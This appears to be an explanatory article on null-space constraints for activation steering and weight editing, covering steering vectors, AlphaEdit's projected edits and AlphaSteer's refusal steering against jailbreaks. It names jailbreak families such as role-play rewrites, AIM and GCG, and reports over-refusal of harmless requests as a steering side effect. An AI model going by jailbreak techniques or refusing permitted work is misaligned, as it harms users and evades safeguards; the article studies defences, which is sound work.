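# Null-space constraints for representation steering: can a model be controlled while its other behaviour stays exactly the same?

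## Steering a model and what it would mean to leave the rest unchanged

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes as it runs. The prompt and the weights, which are the parameters learned in training, stay the same. To make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests more often or flatter its users less, someone computes a vector in advance and adds it to the model's internal state as the model generates text. The method takes little computation and often works, but it also tends to have unintended effects. For example, steering towards refusal can make a model turn down harmless questions or get worse at arithmetic.

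A null-space constraint uses linear algebra to try to prevent steering from changing a model's other behaviour. It restricts the intervention to directions that should have no effect on a chosen set of inputs or outputs. Whether this method can control a model while keeping its other behaviour exactly the same depends on what the constraint holds fixed and how much room it leaves for steering.

### Activations and steering vectors

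A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the surrounding tokens. A last step converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model from Meta that many steering studies use, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. An activation is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and some directions in that space correspond, at least roughly, to things a person can name, such as sentiment or refusal.

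The usual way to find such a direction is the difference in means. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates it with a question about patience: would the model prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week? Braun fills in the impatient answer, runs the model and records the activation at the answer token. Then the same question goes through again with the patient answer filled in. Subtracting one activation from the other leaves whatever differs between the two choices. A single difference also carries a good deal of noise from the particular question, so Braun averages over 250 such pairs. The result is a steering vector v:

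v = (average activation on examples with the behaviour) − (average activation on examples without it)

To steer, one replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where the number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model the other way.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of the steering strength α in a toy model where every token belongs to exactly one concept and training has succeeded perfectly. As α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens of the target concept peak at a larger α than the rest, which leaves a useful range of intermediate strengths. Far above that range, nearly all the probability falls on a handful of tokens and the text becomes incoherent. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions. The choice of α also matters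 when steering is constrained. If a constraint weakens the steering vector, a user may raise α to compensate, which magnifies whatever the constraint failed to remove.

Steering commonly has side effects, even at strengths well within the useful range. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) steered three open-weight models along about fifty behaviours each, using only strengths at which the text stayed fluent. A separate model scored the outputs on 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. Steering one behaviour significantly shifted about 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The median significant shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of strengths. Steering along random directions moved the scores by about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the shifts.

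Of 990 changes that the benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured in behaviours other than the steered one, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Exact preservation would require all 990 to be zero, since an unintended improvement is still a side effect.

### Null space, eigenvalues and projection

The only linear algebra operation needed here is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. For example, (1, 2, 0)·(3, 1, 5) = 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. Two vectors are perpendicular, or orthogonal, when their dot product is zero. If u has length one, u·h is the component of h along u, or how far h extends in that direction.

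A matrix turns one vector into another by taking the vector's dot product with each row of the matrix. The null space of the matrix is the set of directions it sends to zero, which are those orthogonal to every row. Its dimension is the dimension of the whole space minus the number of independent rows. In three dimensions, a matrix with two independent rows has one null direction, and adding a third independent row leaves none.

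A protected set is a sample of prompts on which behaviour is meant to stay the same. Let h₁, …, h_N be the activations for these prompts, and let H be the matrix with these activations as its columns. The directions of interest are the vectors n with n·hᵢ = 0 for every i. Strictly, these form the null space of Hᵀ, whose rows are the protected activations, but papers on steering often call this the null space of H.

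In practice one finds these directions from the square matrix HHᵀ, which stays the same size however many prompts the sample contains. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor. For HHᵀ the eigenvalue has a concrete meaning. If u is an eigenvector of length one, its eigenvalue equals

(u·h₁)² + (u·h₂)² + … + (u·h_N)²

the total squared component of the protected activations along u. An eigenvalue of zero means that no protected activation extends along u at all.

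Few eigenvalues are exactly zero when the sample is large, because each linearly independent activation removes one dimension from the null space. After 4,096 such activations, a model of Llama 2's width has no null space left. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which designs refusal steering to vanish on harmless prompts, therefore treats the smallest p% of the eigenvalues as zero. The share of directions a method treats this way is its null-space ratio. The protected activations are small along these directions, but not zero.

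Projection means removing a vector's components along chosen directions. For one direction u of length one, the projection of v is v − (u·v)u. Removing the components along every direction with a non-zero eigenvalue leaves only the part of v in the null space. A single matrix P can remove all these components at once.

### A map that vanishes and a vector that does not

Two constructions go by similar names and do different things. In one of them the added vector depends on the activation:

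h′ = h + αΔh

Here Δ is a matrix that must satisfy Δhᵢ = 0 for every protected activation hᵢ. This holds when each row of Δ lies in the null space, which we can ensure by setting Δ = Δ̃P for any matrix Δ̃. The simplest case is Δh = (n·h)r, where n is a null direction and r is a steering vector. The factor n·h sets the strength of the steering, and r sets its direction. Only n has to satisfy the constraint. The vector r can point anywhere, even along a protected activation, because n·h is zero on protected prompts.

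The other construction projects the steering vector away from a chosen set of directions that seem sensitive, then uses the resulting fixed vector on every prompt. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) gives an example in which a steering vector for a rhetorical style made the model repeat the word "Imagine" in a loop at strengths above 2. The vector had a large component along the direction whose dot product with the model's final activation gives that token's score. Projecting out this component reduced the looping by 75 to 92%. At the ordinary strengths of 0.5 to 1.0, the original and projected vectors performed about equally well. The projection addressed one unwanted output and was not intended to keep any activation unchanged.

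Steering with a fixed nonzero vector v at strength α adds αv to every activation, so it changes the protected activations even if v is orthogonal to all of them. For example, the protected activation (1, 0, 0) and the steering vector (0, 0, 1) have a dot product of zero, but steering at strength 1 produces (1, 0, 1), which is a different and longer vector. Orthogonality guarantees only that an activation's component along the directions removed from v stays the same. If the rest of the model depended only on the first two coordinates, adding (0, 0, 1) would not change the output, but the later layers of a real model depend on far more directions than the few anyone has listed.

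The method in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) starts from a vector for false refusal, meaning the refusal of requests that only sound dangerous. It projects the direction of true refusal out of this vector, then removes what is left of the vector from the model's activations. Sheng and colleagues plotted activations before and after, and those of harmless prompts had moved substantially.

Orthogonality between two steering vectors also poorly predicts whether steering one behaviour will disturb another. Ong and colleagues tested cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five variants reached 23%. One reason is that a symmetric measure gives the same value whichever of the two behaviours is steered, so it cannot predict side effects that depend on which one it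 is. In the smallest of their models, steering towards thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, while steering towards disclosure reduced thoroughness.

### What "unchanged" can mean

If the map Δ sends a protected prompt's activations exactly to zero at every token where the steering applies, everything the model computes after that layer stays the same, including the output. This is preservation in the sense of the same activations on a sample, and no stronger preservation is possible for the prompts in that sample. Because Δ is linear, the guarantee also covers every weighted sum of protected activations, but it doesn't cover any other activations.

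A looser requirement is that the output distribution, meaning the probabilities of the next token, stays the same, while the activations may change. A small change δ in an activation changes the output scores by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian. If δ lies in the null space of J, the scores do not change to first order. A fixed vector could satisfy this condition even though it changes every activation. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this argument to show that, wherever J has a null space, infinitely many steering vectors have the same first-order effect.

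Their experiments suggest that outputs are insensitive, to some degree, to many directions, which is a weaker claim than exact invariance. They added random vectors, orthogonal to the steering vector, in two models and scored the outputs for traits such as politeness and formality. The average difference, in standard deviations, was 0.119 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.131 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, below the 0.2 that they count as negligible. In a further test with 50 random directions, the average for sentiment was above that threshold, at 0.27 in one model and 0.29 in the other. These tests cannot establish exact invariance, because a vector orthogonal to the steering vector need not lie in the null space of J, and a politeness classifier can miss many changes in the output. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so a direction that is null for one prompt may not be null for the next, and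 the error of the approximation grows with the square of α. A finer tool, such as the output metric, can measure how insensitive the outputs are.

A user wants the model's other behaviour to stay the same on all future inputs. No finite sample can establish that, and there is good evidence that samples mislead. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along seven behaviours, in both directions, without a null-space constraint. Raj picked the most effective strength at which a conservative estimate of the loss stayed within 3 percentage points on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks, covering academic knowledge, science and common sense. Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on other questions.

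Of the 55 settings with any steering, 44 stayed within the 3-point limit on fresh questions from the three protected benchmarks. The damage was larger outside those benchmarks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia articles. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the confidence interval excluded zero in just 14 of 56 conditions, so the average is more reliable than any single result.

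The obvious remedy is to protect more behaviour by adding prompts to the sample until it resembles all the input the model will receive, but this has a drawback that a three-dimensional example can show.

### An example in three dimensions

Suppose the protected activations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their null space is the third axis. The map Δh = (third coordinate of h) × r is zero on both protected activations, so it leaves them exactly unchanged, and it adds the full steering vector r to a target activation (0, 0, 1).

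If we also protect the activation (1, 1, 0.1), the only exact solution is Δ = 0, which does no steering. Because Δ must vanish on (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), its first two columns are zero. Δ(1, 1, 0.1) is therefore a tenth of the third column, so that column must be zero too. The new activation lies almost entirely in the plane of the other two, but its small third coordinate is enough to remove the last free direction.

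The practical solution is to accept a direction that is nearly null. The eigenvalues of HHᵀ are now about 3.007, 1 and 0.0033. The smallest has eigenvector u ≈ (−0.033, −0.033, 1). Treating u as null gives a null-space ratio of one third, and the map becomes Δh = (u·h)r. For a protected activation, u·h should be zero. Its actual size is the leak, the fraction of the steering vector r that is still added to the activation.

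| Activation | Role | Response u·h | Response after scaling up 7.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | protected | −0.033 | −0.25 |
| (0, 1, 0) | protected | −0.033 | −0.25 |
| (1, 1, 0.1) | protected | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0, 1) | target | about 1 | 7.5 |
| (1, 1, 0.2) | target | 0.133 | 1 |

For the target (0, 0, 1) this is a good trade-off, with nearly full strength and a leak of 3%. The target (1, 1, 0.2) has a response of only 0.133, so bringing it to full strength means multiplying the map by about 7.5. This raises the leak on each protected activation to about 0.25, and the first target, if it occurs, receives 7.5 times the intended push.

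The two targets differ in coverage, which is the fraction of an activation's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by the protected set's main directions. Here those directions are the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Coverage is about 0.002 for (0, 0, 1) and about 0.991 for (1, 1, 0.2).

A cleverer choice of matrix would not help with the second target. It is a weighted sum of the protected activations:

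(1, 1, 0.2) = 2 × (1, 1, 0.1) − (1, 0, 0) − (0, 1, 0)

A linear map's effect on the target is therefore twice its effect on the first activation on the right, minus its effects on the other two. If the target receives all of r, the three leaks, with the first counted twice, must add up to at least the length of r, so the largest leak is at least a quarter of that length. The smallest-eigenvalue direction already matches this bound to within rounding. Reducing the largest leak further would require a rule that is not a matrix, such as a threshold that turns steering on only when the third coordinate exceeds 0.15.

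## AlphaEdit: the null-space constraint in editing a model's weights

The null-space constraint is older than activation steering. It comes from continual learning, where a network learns several tasks one after another and tends to get worse at the earlier ones, because training on a new task changes weights that the old tasks relied on. In 2021, Shipeng Wang and colleagues proposed training on new tasks only in the null space of the old tasks' inputs. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and training changes W by ΔW. If ΔWx = 0 for every input the layer received during the old tasks, the layer's output on those tasks stays the same. If this holds at every layer, the network's output stays the same too.

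Storing all the old inputs would take too much memory. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) therefore keeps only their uncentred covariance, which corresponds to HHᵀ above. After each task, the method adds that task's matrix to a running total.

In practice the null space is approximate here too. *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning* (2024) treats the directions with the smallest eigenvalues as null, and sets the cutoff where the curve of sorted eigenvalues bends most sharply. It then mixes some of the identity matrix into the projection, which lets part of the unprojected update through. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) also trains in directions where earlier inputs were small, and calls them an "approximate null subspace".

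### How AlphaEdit computes an edit

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the constraint to knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a language model without retraining it. The test edits are often deliberately false, so that a successful edit can't be mistaken for something the model already knew. One makes the model place Lower Assam, a region of India, in Romania.

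AlphaEdit is a locate-then-edit method. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, whose last step multiplies a vector k by a weight matrix W. Editing methods treat k as a key that encodes a subject and a relation ("Lower Assam", "is located in"), and the result v = Wk as a value that encodes the answer. They first find the layers that matter by adding noise to the model's activations and restoring them piece by piece until the model gives the right answer again. They then use gradient descent to find a new value that makes the model give the new answer. Finally, they compute a change Δ to the weights so that the old key retrieves the new value.

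Let K₁ be the matrix whose columns are the keys of the new facts, and V₁ the matrix of their new values. K₀ holds the keys of knowledge to preserve, with values V₀ = WK₀. MEMIT, the earlier method on which AlphaEdit builds, minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term measures the error on the new facts and the second measures the damage to old ones, so the solution is a compromise. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so K₀ is a sample, usually drawn from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia.

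AlphaEdit replaces Δ with ΔP, where P projects onto the null space of the preserved keys. To build P, one takes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalue zero, makes them the columns of a matrix Û, and sets P = ÛÛᵀ. Each of these eigenvectors is orthogonal to every preserved key, so ÛᵀK₀ = 0 and therefore PK₀ = 0. It follows that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀ = V₀

This is true for any Δ, so the term for old knowledge can go. What remains to minimise is

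‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The middle term is a regulariser, which keeps the change small. The last term protects Kₚ, the keys of facts edited in earlier rounds. Writing R = V₁ − WK₁ for the gap between the new values and what the current weights retrieve, the solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. P depends only on K₀, so one computation serves for all later edits.

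### What the equation leaves open

The formula is easier to read for a first edit of a single fact, with key k and gap r. It then reduces to

ΔP = r(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²)

The edited key receives the fraction ‖Pk‖²/(1 + ‖Pk‖²) of the intended change. If k has squared length 10 and lies entirely in the null space, that fraction is 10/11, or 91%. If nine tenths of the squared length lies in protected directions, the fraction drops to one half. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) also describes edits losing strength when the new key overlaps the directions that existing keys occupy.

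Any other key q receives r multiplied by (Pk·Pq)/(1 + ‖Pk‖²). This multiplier is zero when q lies in the protected subspace, but it need not be zero for keys outside it. A paraphrase of the edited fact should receive a large share of the change, and a question about a neighbouring region should receive none. If both fall outside the sample, the projection contains no information that distinguishes them. A prompt produces a key at every token, so a preserved fact is safe only if the protected subspace contains all of those keys.

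The protection is also only approximate for the protected keys, because a large sample of keys, like a large sample of activations, leaves almost no exact null space. Fang and colleagues count every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as null, so PK₀ is only close to zero. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) calculates that, in the case it considers, 6,400 independent keys are enough to make the matrix invertible, which leaves no null space. In practice, MEMIT uses 44 million tokens. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) conclude that the true null space usually contains only the zero vector, in which case an exact P would allow no edits.

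### Results after 2,000 edits

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to each of Llama 3 8B, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT2-XL (1.5 billion). Suresh and Hariharan reran the experiments with the released code in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (June 2026). The table gives percentages on CounterFact, a benchmark of false facts. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar, unedited subjects on which the model still favours the correct answer.

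| Model | Measure | Unedited | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Efficacy | 7.85 | 65.65 | 98.90 | 99.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | Specificity | 89.48 | 51.56 | 67.88 | 68.96 |
| GPT-J | Efficacy | 16.22 | 98.55 | 99.75 | 99.80 |
| GPT-J | Specificity | 83.11 | 63.64 | 75.48 | 75.70 |
| GPT2-XL | Efficacy | 22.23 | 94.70 | 99.50 | 99.50 |
| GPT2-XL | Specificity | 78.53 | 60.50 | 66.39 | 66.05 |

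AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT on both measures in all three models, and the rerun confirms its scores, but they are still far from exact preservation. In Llama 3 8B, specificity fell by about 21 points, so on many facts that nobody had edited, the model came to give the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. When Fang and colleagues computed K₀ from a tenth of the data, specificity in the same model fell further, from 67.88 to 56.12, while efficacy fell only to 95.21.

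General ability held up better. In the original experiments, Llama 3 8B kept its scores on six language tasks through 3,000 edits.

Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the reported quality of the generated text. Fang and colleagues had scored the text for consistency, meaning its similarity to a reference article, and reported 32.40 for the edited Llama 3 8B. Suresh and Hariharan got 3.44. A fault in the released code, which mishandles batches of prompts of different lengths, seems to be part of the cause. Replacing the faulty function brought the unedited models closer to the published scores, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether another fault or the editing itself caused this. A model can write badly and still do well on efficacy and specificity, because those metrics only compare the probabilities of two answers.

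### Newer models and longer runs

The results varied on newer models. After 2,000 edits, efficacy reached 99.80% in Qwen2.5-3B, 97.45% in Llama 3.2 3B and 91.70% in Llama 3.2 1B. Specificity fell by 4 points in the Qwen model, but by 21 and 25 points in the two Llama models.

In Gemma 2 2B, efficacy reached only 45.25%, and accuracy on the edited facts in ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark, fell from 10.85% to 0.43%. Suresh and Hariharan point to a normalisation step in this model that rescales the feed-forward network's output before the next layer receives it, whereas AlphaEdit's formula assumes the output is not rescaled. This could explain why edits miss their target, but it would not break an exact constraint, because if the output for a protected key is the same before normalisation, it is the same afterwards.

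The failure on Phi-3 3.8B is harder to interpret. Efficacy rose only from 46.35% before editing to 48.85% after. But in this test format, the unedited model gave Berlin a slightly higher probability than Paris as the capital of France, so the benchmark hardly measured its knowledge.

Suresh and Hariharan also continued to 10,000 edits, more than three times the original maximum. They tested general ability after every thousand, along with XSTest, a safety benchmark that mixes prompts a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. These are the F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Llama 3 8B:

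| Edits | Academic knowledge (MMLU) | Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | Refusal (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The refusal score dipped, recovered and then collapsed between 5,000 and 6,000 edits. If the score averages over dangerous and harmless prompts, 0.33 is roughly what a model would get by treating every prompt alike. We therefore can't tell from the score whether the edited model refused everything or nothing, but either way it had stopped distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones.

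Llama 3.2 3B broke down much sooner. Its MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000 edits and to 0.09 after 2,000, when efficacy was still above 97%. This decline occurred well within the range where AlphaEdit had looked stable, and the editing scores did not reflect it. The MMLU scores of GPT-J and GPT2-XL had less room to fall, since both began below 0.20.

The editing scores for the longest runs are weaker evidence that the protection runs out than Llama 3 8B's steady decline on general tasks. At 5,000 edits, efficacy was 48 to 49% in all four models, which is about chance level. By 10,000 edits, it had recovered to 97.83% in GPT-J and 69.35% in Llama 3 8B. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up at around 5,000 edits, but this doesn't explain the recovery, because a full null space would not empty again. They acknowledge that GPT-J's recovery may be an artefact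 of the evaluation.

### How much the projection contributed

Besides adding the projection, AlphaEdit replaces MEMIT's K₀K₀ᵀ term with the regulariser I. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the two changes separately in *FisherEdit*. In Llama 3 8B, only a few dozen of more than 14,000 directions had eigenvalues above the threshold, so P was almost the identity matrix and removed very little. Over about 1,000 edits, switching off the projection but keeping the regulariser barely changed efficacy or specificity. Weakening the regulariser made the edits unstable. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) also argues that the projection is redundant, because the keys of new facts already lie in the approximate null space.

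When Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold so that P removed more directions, specificity improved but efficacy dropped sharply. Some of the directions that carry old knowledge are also needed to write new facts.

With the usual threshold, each edit can slightly change the layer's output on the preserved keys, and these changes add up. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues found that the total change grew steadily and often exceeded MEMIT's. They then made 5,000 CounterFact edits one at a time, a harder setting than batches of 100. AlphaEdit's efficacy fell to zero in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B, where MEMIT still reached 87.1% and 85.3%. In GPT-J, AlphaEdit did better, reaching 95.9% to MEMIT's 74.5%.

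Their own method, BetaEdit, restores the penalty on changes to K₀ and recomputes P every 1,000 edits so that it also covers the facts edited so far. *EvoEdit* (2025) likewise updates the null space as edits accumulate. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, BetaEdit had an efficacy of 73.2%, and the model's general ability was largely intact. Without the penalty, or without the projection for earlier edits, efficacy was zero. So a projection can matter over long runs if it is updated to cover earlier edits and a penalty limits the changes it still allows.

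### From weights to activations

AlphaSteer borrows this projection for refusal steering, with activations in place of keys. The algebra carries over unchanged, and so do its limits.

Steering avoids the build-up that occurs over thousands of edits. Each edit permanently changes the weights that the next one starts from, whereas a steering map is computed once, and switching it off restores the original model. But steering has its own difficulties. An edit targets a few keys, usually at the last token of a subject's name, and the new value determines its size. A steering map has to respond to a whole class of prompts, often at every token, and at whatever strength the user chooses. An unintended change at one token can also affect the text that follows, because later tokens depend on earlier ones. Steering also has fewer dimensions to work with. In Llama 3 8B, an activation has 4,096 entries,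 while a key has 14,336.

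## AlphaSteer: refusal steering that vanishes on harmless prompts

Chatbots often answer a dangerous request they would otherwise refuse if someone rewrites it as a role-play, a programming exercise or a coded message. Such a rewrite is called a jailbreak. One defence is to steer with a refusal vector, the average activation on prompts the model refuses minus the average on prompts it answers. At a high enough strength, this stops nearly every jailbreak but also makes the model refuse harmless requests.

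A better refusal vector does not remove the problem. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several vectors, each taken from a different kind of refusal, at a range of steering strengths. Refusal of harmful prompts and refusal of harmless ones rose together. Vectors from safety refusals took effect at lower strengths than vectors from refusals where the model lacked an ability or enough information, but at high strengths all the vectors behaved almost identically.

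The alternative is to make the steering vector depend on the prompt. Conditional activation steering (CAST) compares a prompt's activations with a stored pattern and adds the refusal vector only if they match. AlphaSteer instead computes the vector to add by multiplying the activations by a matrix built to map harmless activations to zero and harmful ones to the refusal vector.

### Deriving the matrix

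Let H_b be the matrix whose columns are the activations of the protected set, which here consists of harmless prompts, and let H_m hold the activations of harmful prompts at the same layer. AlphaSteer replaces each activation h with

h′ = h + λΔh

where λ is the steering strength, written α in the earlier formulas. Each steered layer has its own Δ, which has to meet two requirements:

ΔH_b = 0

ΔH_m ≈ R

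Every column of R is the same refusal vector r. The first requirement leaves the activations of harmless prompts unchanged, and the second steers every harmful prompt towards refusal at full strength.

The first step is the same as AlphaEdit's, with H_b in place of the preserved keys. It gives a projection P for which PH_b = 0, so Δ = Δ̃P meets the first requirement for any matrix Δ̃.

This leaves Δ̃ free to meet the second requirement as well as it can. Sheng and colleagues choose it by regularised least squares, minimising

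‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + γ‖Δ̃P‖²

The first term is the error on harmful prompts. The second, weighted by a positive number γ, keeps the matrix small. Without it, a null space of 2,000 dimensions would let the regression fit as many as 2,000 independent harmful activations perfectly, including their accidental features, and the learned matrix might work badly on new attacks.

Setting the derivative with respect to Δ̃ to zero gives

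Δ̃(PH_mH_mᵀP + γP) = RH_mᵀP

and therefore

Δ̃ = RH_mᵀP(PH_mH_mᵀP + γP)⁺

The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse. The matrix in brackets has no ordinary inverse, because P sends some directions to zero. The pseudoinverse inverts it on the remaining directions and sends the others to zero. The formula gives the answer in one calculation, so no training loop is needed.

The formula becomes simpler once we use the fact that all the columns of R are equal. The whole map then reduces to

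Δh = (w·h)r

with

w = (PH_mH_mᵀP + γP)⁺PH_m**1**

where **1** is a vector of ones. This is the simplest null-space map, (n·h)r, with w in place of n. In Llama-3.1-8B, Δ has nearly 17 million entries, but all of them come from two vectors of 4,096 entries each. The vector w acts as a detector. Its dot product with an activation should be close to 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and that number sets how much of r the model receives.

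The regression uses only harmful activations and has no term that penalizes nonzero outputs from w on harmless prompts. Only P protects those prompts, by removing the directions their activations occupy before the regression begins. If P misses part of a harmless activation, the regression can use that part.

### Why an exact constraint would leave no steering

The protected set contains about 14,900 prompts. An activation has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, the other two models that Sheng and colleagues tested. Even if each prompt contributes only one activation, there are about four times as many protected activations as dimensions.

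Once 4,096 of Llama's protected activations are linearly independent, no null space is left, so P = 0 and Δ = 0, and the model runs unsteered. A null space would remain only if all 14,900 activations lay exactly in a lower-dimensional subspace, and real activations generally do not.

AlphaSteer works because it imposes the constraint only approximately. It treats the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero, which leaves 2,458 directions available for steering in Llama and 2,150 in the other two models, and it protects the remaining 1,638 or 1,434. Harmless prompts therefore get what the abstract calls a "nearly zero vector". Because AlphaSteer fixes the share of directions, its projection always removes 40% of them, whereas AlphaEdit's fixed eigenvalue threshold left its projection close to the identity in Llama 3 8B.

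The total size of what P leaves behind is easy to state. If h₁, …, h_N are the protected activations, then

‖Ph₁‖² + … + ‖Ph_N‖² = the sum of the eigenvalues treated as zero

The approximation is therefore good when those eigenvalues add up to a tiny fraction of the total. It can still be poor for an individual prompt, because a few of the 14,900 prompts may account for most of that small sum.

A smaller protected set would make the protection exact. With 1,000 prompts and one activation from each, Llama has at least 3,096 exactly null directions. AlphaSteer uses only 2,458, so all of them could be exactly null, and steering would not change the protected activations at all. The same holds for any protected set of up to 1,638 activations. With 3,000 independent activations, the exact null space has only 1,096 dimensions, so more than half of the directions used for steering are only approximately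 null.

However, the exact guarantee would cover very little, because a thousand prompts are a small sample of what people ask a chatbot. The calculation would treat 3,096 directions as equally harmless, although many of them would appear in the activations of the next thousand prompts. The choice of 2,458 directions from those 3,096 would also be arbitrary, because their eigenvalues would all be zero. Adding prompts gives up exact protection for the original sample, but it shows more accurately which directions other harmless prompts use.

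### Coverage and the size of the leak

For a prompt outside the protected set, what matters is how much of its activation P fails to remove. If c is the coverage of an activation h, then

‖Ph‖² = (1 − c)‖h‖²

Because w lies entirely in the directions that P keeps, w·h is the same as w·Ph. It follows that

|w·h| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖h‖ √(1 − c)

An activation with coverage 1 receives no steering, whether or not its prompt was in the protected set. A mathematics problem can therefore go unsteered even if the protected set contains no mathematics, as long as the protected prompts span the directions it uses. For comparison, a random vector would have an average coverage of only 0.4 in Llama, because the protected subspace has 40% of the dimensions.

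Because of the square root, a small gap in coverage leaves more of an activation outside the protected subspace than one might expect. An activation with coverage 0.99 still has a tenth of its length outside the subspace, and one with coverage 0.999 has about 3%.

Coverage gives an upper limit on the leak, and the actual leak also depends on direction. If the regression has a single harmful activation h to learn from, the formula matches AlphaEdit's for a single fact, with γ in place of 1. The harmful activation receives the fraction

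‖Ph‖² / (γ + ‖Ph‖²)

of the refusal vector, and any other activation q receives

(Ph·Pq) / (γ + ‖Ph‖²)

Suppose h and q have the same length, with a coverage of 0.95 for the harmful h and 0.999 for the harmless q. After the projection, what remains of q is about 14% as long as what remains of h. If the two remainders point the same way, q receives about 14% of the push that h receives. If they point in unrelated directions, their cosine similarity in a space of 2,458 dimensions is typically about 0.02, and q receives roughly 0.3% of the push.

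A request for a cake recipe can thus have imperfect coverage and still receive almost no steering. The risk is greater for a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, because the part of its activation that remains after projection is more likely to point in the same direction as a harmful prompt's. Low coverage therefore doesn't show that AlphaSteer will disturb a prompt, though high coverage is good evidence that it won't.

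High coverage also shields harmful prompts from steering. If a jailbreak is so similar to ordinary text that 99.9% of its activation's squared length lies in the protected subspace, little remains for w to act on. The user could raise λ to compensate, but this would multiply every leak by the same factor.

### Results on three models

Sheng and colleagues took 100 harmful questions from AdvBench, a standard collection of such requests, and disguised them with seven families of jailbreak: AIM, AutoDAN, Cipher, GCG, Jailbroken, PAIR and ReNeLLM. GPT-4o judged whether the model had withstood each attack. Four tests measured utility:

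- the share of safe questions in XSTest that the model answered
- the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, where the unsteered model scores 50%
- accuracy on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems
- accuracy on GSM8K

The utility score is the average of the four. Besides the plain refusal vector and CAST, the comparison includes Jailbreak Antidote, which adjusts only a small part of each activation, and the method from *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*. In the table, "refused" is the average percentage of attacks the model withstood. Several of the published averages do not match the scores for the individual attacks, so the table uses averages recomputed from those scores.

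| Method | Llama: refused | Llama: utility | Qwen: refused | Qwen: utility | Gemma: refused | Gemma: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.4 | 67.1 | 20.6 | 77.6 | 24.7 | 63.8 |
| Plain refusal vector | 100 | 29.1 | 100 | 19.8 | 99.4 | 2.4 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 77.0 | 64.0 | 47.1 | 63.9 | 29.9 | 53.4 |
| Surgical | 82.9 | 59.3 | 80.3 | 53.5 | 34.3 | 59.2 |
| CAST | 83.1 | 30.3 | 67.3 | 30.1 | 73.0 | 25.3 |
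| AlphaSteer | 92.7 | 67.3 | 97.3 | 75.9 | 98.1 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer has the best combination of utility and success against attacks in every model. Its success against attacks is 1 to 7 points lower than the plain vector's, but it recovers nearly all of the utility that the plain vector destroys.

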